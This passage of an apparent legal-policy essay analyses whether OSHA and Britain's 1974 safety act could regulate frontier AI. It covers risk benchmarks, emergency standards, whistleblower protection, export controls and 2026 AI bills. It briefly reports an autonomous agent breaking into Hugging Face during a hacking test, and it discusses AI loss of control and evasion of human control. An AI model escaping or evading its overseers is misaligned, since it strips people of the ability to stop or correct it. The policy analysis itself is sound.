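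Most of this does not appear to be in force as of December 2026. Only provisions connected with the guidelines for union inspections took effect at once. SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, says the rest will start by proclamation after it has published those guidelines, which it is still developing. The law firm Holding Redlich instead reads the Act as allowing the main duties to start before the guidelines are published.

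The new duties protect only workers, including people whose work a business influences or directs. A delivery platform may therefore owe these duties to riders it does not employ, but they do not cover a pedestrian knocked down by a hurried rider. The pedestrian has to rely on an older provision, section 19(2) of the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, which resembles Britain's section 3 and protects "other persons" from a business's work. Naming AI therefore made the law clearer for workers but did not extend it to anyone new outside the workplace.

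Other Australian governments may follow. Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026) reports that a national review of the country's model safety laws listed AI as an area to monitor for possible regulation. According to *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement from the ACTU, the main union federation, the federal government has separately announced AI legislation with its own regulator. The government evidently does not expect workplace law to be enough.

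### How much depends on the wording

The difference in who is protected comes almost entirely from the statutes' wording. If Congress replaced "each of his employees" in the general duty clause with the British phrase about persons who may be affected, OSHA could protect SeaWorld's audience and hospital patients as well as trainers and nurses.

The exclusion of everyday risks depends less on the statute's wording. The US Supreme Court based it on the word "occupational", which section 3 does not contain, but British judges have developed a weaker version from the word "risk". Any broad safety duty probably needs a similar limit, because employers would otherwise be liable for ordinary accidents, such as a child getting hurt jumping off a step.

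Even with the British wording, an American rule on the scale of OSHA's COVID-19 standard might not survive in court. Under the major questions doctrine, which concerns how much power Congress has given an agency, a court might demand clearer authorization because the wording was so broad. HSE avoids that problem under section 3 because Parliament imposed the duty itself and HSE enforces it against one employer at a time. The general duty clause works the same way, so it would be the more natural place for Congress to add the British language.

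This breadth leaves employers uncertain about what the law requires. In Pump Court's *Risk not want not* (2015), the barrister Austin Stoton complained that the courts had given lawyers almost no guidance on what counts as a risk, beyond hinting that it might mean something different in a school than at an airport. He had a point, since *Porter* offers a list of factors and the Luton judges left most of the dispute to the jury. An AI developer would have to release a model without knowing whether a jury might later consider its safeguards criminally inadequate. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI, which could help if it covers risks to the public.

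Because section 3 covers so much, HSE also has to choose which incidents to investigate. Its policy for choosing, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, calls the section's scope "very broad". One of its examples is illness in a house that a contractor has insulated with urea-formaldehyde foam, the product the CPSC tried to ban. HSE generally does not get involved in such cases once the work is finished, unless someone has died or been seriously injured and a breach of section 3 was probably the cause or a significant factor. So although the Act does not require proof that a breach caused an injury, HSE may want evidence that one did before it investigates. If it took the same approach to published model weights, it would usually act only after serious harm.

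Local councils, rather than HSE, might be responsible for enforcing the Act against AI developers. Councils generally enforce it in offices, where most AI developers work. An inspector employed by a London borough could therefore have to judge whether a frontier model was safe to release.

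## Frontier AI harms under the workplace safety tests

Unlike a British inspector, OSHA could act on a frontier model only if it found an employee in danger and an employer responsible for that employee. The table applies OSHA's main tests to four harms, ordered from most to least like an ordinary industrial accident.

| Harm | Who is exposed? | Which employer owes the duty? | Does the job raise the danger? | Is the risk significant? | What is feasible? |
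|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a developer's own staff | People who test models using microbes, chemicals or robots | The developer, or a contractor that runs the laboratory | Yes | Probably, for hazardous materials | Containment, expert supervision, physical shut-offs |
| Injury at a firm using AI agents | Workers near equipment that an agent controls | The firm using the agent | Yes | Depends on the equipment | Physical locks, human approval of dangerous steps |
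| Biological or cyber attack made easier by a model | Everyone | Each worker's own employer | Only in some jobs, such as nursing or power repair | Possibly | Protective equipment for workers, and safeguards in the model itself |
| Loss of control over a system | Potentially everyone | The developer, but only toward its own staff | Usually not | Disputed | Containment and a reliable way to shut the system down |

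### From the laboratory to the whole public

Most employees of an AI company face the dangers of an ordinary office, but some work with physical materials. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help a beginner grow a virus by asking beginners to grow a relatively harmless microbe in a laboratory with the model's instructions. A wrong instruction could cause a burn or an infection. These people face the danger only because of their job, so OSHA clearly has authority over it.

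The significant-risk test measures the danger to each worker, so it doesn't matter to the test that very few people do this work. But the small number limits the evidence. If 200 people did such work and each had a one-in-45,000 chance of dying from it every year (OSHA's usual benchmark spread over a working life), we would expect one death every 225 years. OSHA could not prove such a risk from accident records, so it would have to rely on near misses and on what microbiologists already know about the organisms.

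An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a factory's maintenance agent wrongly records a repair as finished and restarts a conveyor while a mechanic is reaching into it. The factory owes the mechanic a duty, and OSHA's existing standard on cutting power during repairs fits this case. It requires a physical means of isolating the machine, and a push button or control circuit does not count. If the factory follows the rule, the agent can't restart the conveyor. OSHA also requires employers to test the air in a dangerous confined space before anyone enters, whatever a computer reports. Rules like these protect against AI errors because they don't depend on software being right.

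OSHA would have more difficulty if one company's AI agent injured another company's workers over the internet. The workers' own employer would owe them a duty, but it might have had no way to prevent the attack. The case law on shared building sites might not help OSHA, because a computer network is not obviously a shared site.

A biological or cyber attack would mainly endanger the public, though some workers would face greater danger because of their jobs. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, two of whom worked at a mail-sorting center in Washington. OSHA could require an employer to protect mail sorters, or a hospital to protect the nurses who treat victims. But if an AI model had helped the attacker, the model's developer would not be these workers' employer, so OSHA could address the consequences of the attack much more easily than its source.

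Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. In a limited example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking ability that used an unreleased model. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack. A break-in like this would concern OSHA only if it could physically injure an employee. A much worse escape might injure many people, but engineers at the laboratory would probably be in no more danger than workers elsewhere.

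### A risk can be significant and universal

OSHA's benchmark for a significant risk, one death per 1,000 workers over 45 years, corresponds to a yearly risk of about 2.2 in 100,000. If a hazard gives each worker a chance *p* of dying every year, the chance of dying from it within 45 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^45, which reaches 0.001 when *p* is about 0.000022. For risks this small, dividing 0.001 by 45 gives almost the same answer.

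In a population of about 340 million, that rate would mean around 7,600 deaths a year. Some everyday dangers kill far more people. Homicide, for example, killed more than 20,000 Americans a year in the early 2020s, or about six in every 100,000. Over 45 years that comes to nearly three deaths per 1,000 people, yet the Supreme Court cited crime as an example of a universal risk.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose that each year there was a one-in-450 chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 1% of the population. Everyone's yearly risk of dying in one would be one in 45,000, which is OSHA's benchmark. The risk to a bank clerk would therefore be significant, but it would also be universal, because the clerk's retired mother would face the same risk. A higher estimate would not make the risk less universal, because it would raise it equally for both.

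OSHA might also have to count only the risk that employees face during working hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so if a danger were constant day and night, the total yearly risk would have to reach almost 10 in 100,000 for the share at work to meet the benchmark.

### Why forecasts of AI risk make poor findings

Public estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

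Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance of a bad outcome does not specify deaths, a period or a particular kind of model, so OSHA could not convert it into a risk to workers without making up most of the inputs. If he had meant a one-in-four chance of death for everyone within 45 years, the risk would be 250 times OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers. If only 1% of the bad outcomes he had in mind killed everyone, the risk would be 2.5 deaths per 1,000, which is still above the benchmark.

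A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced more careful forecasts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among people with strong records of predicting other events. Spread evenly over the period, even the lower figure comes to almost five deaths per 100,000 people a year, more than twice the benchmark. A court that accepted either estimate would therefore reach the same result on the significant-risk test.

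A court might accept neither. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, and a good record of forecasting elections or oil prices may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The benzene estimates were crude, but they started from counted leukemia deaths and a measurable concentration. By contrast, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out in analyzing a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. OpenAI's proposal also uses the term "severe risk" without defining it.

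OSHA could cite the benzene decision, which left room for cautious assumptions and for risks that nobody can quantify. A challenger would answer that predicting catastrophes from AI is not OSHA's specialty. The Supreme Court wrote in 2022 that even general public health "falls outside of OSHA's sphere of expertise".

OSHA would do better with narrower evidence, such as an experiment in which beginners who used a certain model completed more steps toward making a poison than beginners who used only a search engine. That would show how the model could contribute to deaths, but not how often people would try to make a poison or that the danger is greater at work.

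### An emergency standard for laboratory staff

Suppose OSHA issued an emergency temporary standard for employees who use pathogens, toxic chemicals or robots to test what a frontier model can do. The employer would have to provide suitable containment, have an expert review the model's instructions before anyone followed them, and install a physical switch to cut power to any equipment the model controlled.

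This resembles the Supreme Court's example of researchers who work with the COVID-19 virus, whom OSHA could plainly protect. The employer brings the hazard into the workplace on purpose, and the precautions end when the employee goes home. The rule would apply to few employers and cost little by the industry's standards, so it would be unlikely to trigger the major questions doctrine. OSHA could describe an untested combination of pathogens and model-written instructions as a "new hazard", or rely on the provision's reference to harmful agents.

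The weak point of an emergency AI laboratory standard would be proving the emergency. OSHA would have to prove a grave danger, and the Court said the agency may use its emergency power "only in the narrowest of circumstances". In 1984 the Fifth Circuit rejected an emergency asbestos standard even though OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would eventually prevent about 80 deaths. For an AI laboratory standard, OSHA might have no deaths to point to. A challenger could also argue that the emergency rule was unnecessary, because OSHA could cite a careless laboratory under the general duty clause and has standards on laboratory chemicals and bloodborne pathogens.

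The emergency standard would therefore probably survive a challenge to OSHA's authority but might fail for lack of evidence. A permanent standard would be easier to defend, because OSHA would only have to show a significant risk. An emergency standard would make more sense if several laboratories had just exposed staff to a dangerous organism in the same kind of test.

### An emergency standard for model releases

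Suppose OSHA prohibited employers from releasing a frontier model, or publishing its weights, until the model had passed safety tests. The tests would check whether the model could help with biological or cyber attacks and whether it tried to evade human control. Developers already run tests of this kind, so the rule would be at least partly feasible. It would be harder to justify as a workplace safety rule, because it would mainly protect the public rather than workers.

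The developer's own staff would have been using the model for weeks or months before its release. If the model endangered them, a test just before release would come too late, so OSHA could hardly call the test necessary to protect them. Employees of other companies might be safer if the developer withheld a dangerous model, but mostly in the same way as everyone else, so a court would probably call the danger a universal risk, like COVID-19.

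The rule's scale would also count against it. It would bind only the frontier laboratories, which Khan numbers at roughly five, but it would decide which products they could offer to hundreds of millions of people. Justice Gorsuch described OSHA's earlier emergency rules as "comparatively modest" and as addressing dangers found mainly inside workplaces, such as asbestos. OSHA has never used an emergency rule to control the release of a general-purpose technology.

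A government lawyer defending the release standard would start with the 2022 dissent. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan wrote that the emergency provision exists so that OSHA can deal with emergencies, and that Congress had not mentioned COVID-19 in 1970 because it "could not predict the future". Congress could not have predicted frontier AI either. The dissenters would also have let OSHA act against any hazard that workplace conditions help create.

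That last point works better for AI than it did for COVID-19. The virus entered offices from outside, whereas employees build a frontier model at work, on computers their employer controls. The majority called the virus "untethered" from the workplace, and that description does not fit a model. The Supreme Court has not considered a hazard that starts in one workplace and then endangers everyone equally, so the government would have a serious argument that such a hazard is occupational.

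Even the dissenters accepted that OSHA can protect only employees. Their reasoning could support a rule requiring developers to test a model's containment before their own staff start using it, at least where a failure could physically hurt those staff. It would not support a rule meant to protect members of the public from a poisoner. The dissenters' view also did not prevail, and one of them, Justice Breyer, has since retired.

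OSHA has one useful precedent for regulating a supplier to protect other companies' workers. Its hazard communication standard requires manufacturers and importers of hazardous chemicals to identify the dangers and send safety data sheets to business customers. A similar permanent rule could require AI developers to warn business customers about known failures that might injure workers, such as an agent's tendency to restart machinery without checking. Employers would then learn of these failures sooner, and OSHA could more easily prove that employers had recognized the hazard. But OSHA has not used the standard to decide which chemicals companies may sell.

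### Complaints, records and inspections

OSHA could take several smaller steps without a new emergency standard. Section 11(c) of the OSH Act forbids anyone to fire or otherwise punish an employee for making a complaint under or related to the Act, testifying about it, or exercising a right it provides. Labor Department regulations extend this protection to good-faith complaints made directly to the employer. An employee who is punished has 30 days to complain to the department, which can sue for reinstatement and back pay. Courts have generally held that employees cannot bring the case themselves.

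Section 11(c) protects a technician who reports that a laboratory robot's emergency stop doesn't work. It probably doesn't protect an engineer who warns a senator that a new model can help people make nerve gas, because the regulations require a complaint to another agency to concern conditions at the workplace, not only the safety of the general public. If the engineer reported that a model had twice taken control of laboratory equipment and might also escape onto the internet, section 11(c) should cover the complaint, because part of it concerns danger to staff. Employees of AI companies might therefore have to describe a public danger as a workplace one to get any protection from OSHA.

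Some states have laws written for the engineer's situation. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the public. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in the summary *United States* that Connecticut's law focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would similarly protect reports about serious dangers from AI to public safety or national security.

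OSHA's record-keeping rules have a similar limit. Every covered employer must report a work-related death within eight hours, and a hospitalization, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours. Many employers must also keep a log of injuries and illnesses, but OSHA exempts several industries it considers low-hazard, including software publishing and computer services, so many AI developers probably don't keep one. Neither the reports nor the log would include a system that escapes from a test without injuring an employee.

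The OSH Act lets OSHA require records that help explain the causes and prevention of occupational accidents. OSHA's safety standard for chemical plants already makes employers investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic chemical release, even if it did not. OSHA could write a similar rule for AI-controlled equipment that moves unexpectedly near people. The investigations could produce the evidence needed for a later safety standard. The rule would cover an AI's escape onto the internet only if the escape could have injured workers.

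OSHA inspectors can enter a workplace at reasonable times, question employees in private and demand documents. If the employer refuses to let them in, they need a warrant. At an AI laboratory, they could examine the robots, the chemical storage and any test results that bear on the safety of staff. They would have a much weaker claim to results showing whether an AI model could help a terrorist, and the company could ask a court to block a demand for them. Few workplace inspectors would know how to assess such results.

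In an emergency, OSHA can ask a federal court to stop a practice in "any place of employment" that could cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could prevent it. Although the provision does not say that the person in danger must be an employee, the rest of the Act concerns employment, and the provision goes on to describe orders that keep people away from a dangerous location. A court would therefore be more likely to use it to clear a laboratory than to shut down a model that threatened the public.

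### What the government used instead

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, looked for existing federal powers that the government could use to track or license frontier models. Its survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, deliberately includes unlikely candidates, such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law, but not the OSH Act or the CPSA. LawAI rated export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national defense, among the most promising, but concluded that existing powers could not support a complete system of oversight.

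The Biden administration's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued his own order on advanced AI. Under it, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order says this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

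Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit people who were not US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for all users the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the company thought a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

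Export law suited the government because it covers software and data as well as physical goods. An "export" under the regulations can include showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The department did not have to find an endangered employee, a consumer product or an injury, and it could act by letter. Lawfare describes the episode as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

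Export law was still a poor fit. Harvard Law Review notes that the department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Phillips-Robins, a critic quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, said that export laws are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products". Gorsuch made much the same complaint about OSHA in 2022. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government imposed the preclearance system that its own order had disclaimed.

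Export controls also leave much of the danger unaddressed because they depend on who receives a technology. They offer little protection against an American who uses AI to poison people, or against a system that escapes from an American laboratory. The June directive affected American users only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. LawAI notes that the regulations generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, so they would do little to restrain a developer that published its model's weights.

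The government has since returned to voluntary measures, at least formally. AP reports that in September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external safety audits. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. The Center for American Progress thinks the June intervention turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing". That seems right for companies that expect the government to use export controls again, but a company that wanted to resist would have no clear statute to consult.

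### What the 2026 bills would add

Lawmakers have proposed several bills that would create such a statute. None of them depends on finding that an employee is in danger or that a consumer product is dangerous.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, and orders suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Dangers to the public, and serious incidents that injure nobody |
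| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards, with government evaluators testing models inside companies | Dangers that arise before release, including loss of control |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | The lack of any licensing power |
| American AI Security Act | Review by the National Security Agency before release | Models that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks |
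| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to keep systems stoppable, and government power to order a shutdown | Dangerous systems already in use |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | The lack of guidance for firms that use agents |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

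Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act on the prospect of a single incident that would kill 50 Americans. If such incidents were the only danger, it would take about 150 of them a year to reach OSHA's benchmark for the whole population.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Developers would have to report loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. These reports would supply some of the evidence missing from OSHA's injury records. The summary lists no protection for employees who report dangers, so the bill would not replace section 11(c).

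The AI Kill Switch Act also has a gap and may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before sponsors introduced the bill. The bill covers only incidents that involve systems companies offer to others and that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the breach may have met neither condition.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem most directly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' abilities, and require humans to oversee AI research done by AI systems. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a duty to outsiders that the OSH Act lacks. However, most of these provisions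 would take effect only after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would come closest to the hypothetical release standard because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would test models itself. It would normally have 30 days, which could be extended by 30 more, and a developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. That would protect companies from endless delay, but the quality of the review would depend on whether the agency had enough qualified staff to finish it in time.

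According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, senators have also worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A broad duty of care could become the nearest American equivalent to section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act, though its reach would depend on whom it protected and who could enforce it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

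Any of these laws would give an agency the clear authorization that OSHA lacks. A numerical definition like the FRONTIER Act's would also help against a nondelegation challenge, because it specifies which harms count. The agency would still have to support its findings with evidence, and the law would not make forecasts more reliable. But developers would have to produce test results and incident reports, and the agency would not have to show that the danger was worse at work than elsewhere.

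Passing a law will be difficult even after Democrats take control of Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259–173 or more in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and both are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who favors letting the industry police itself.

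States may act sooner. California's governor has recommended letting the state shut down a model in an emergency and limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research run by AI. The state legislature returns on December 7. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in some of these areas, but Trahan's November revision would let states keep stronger protections.
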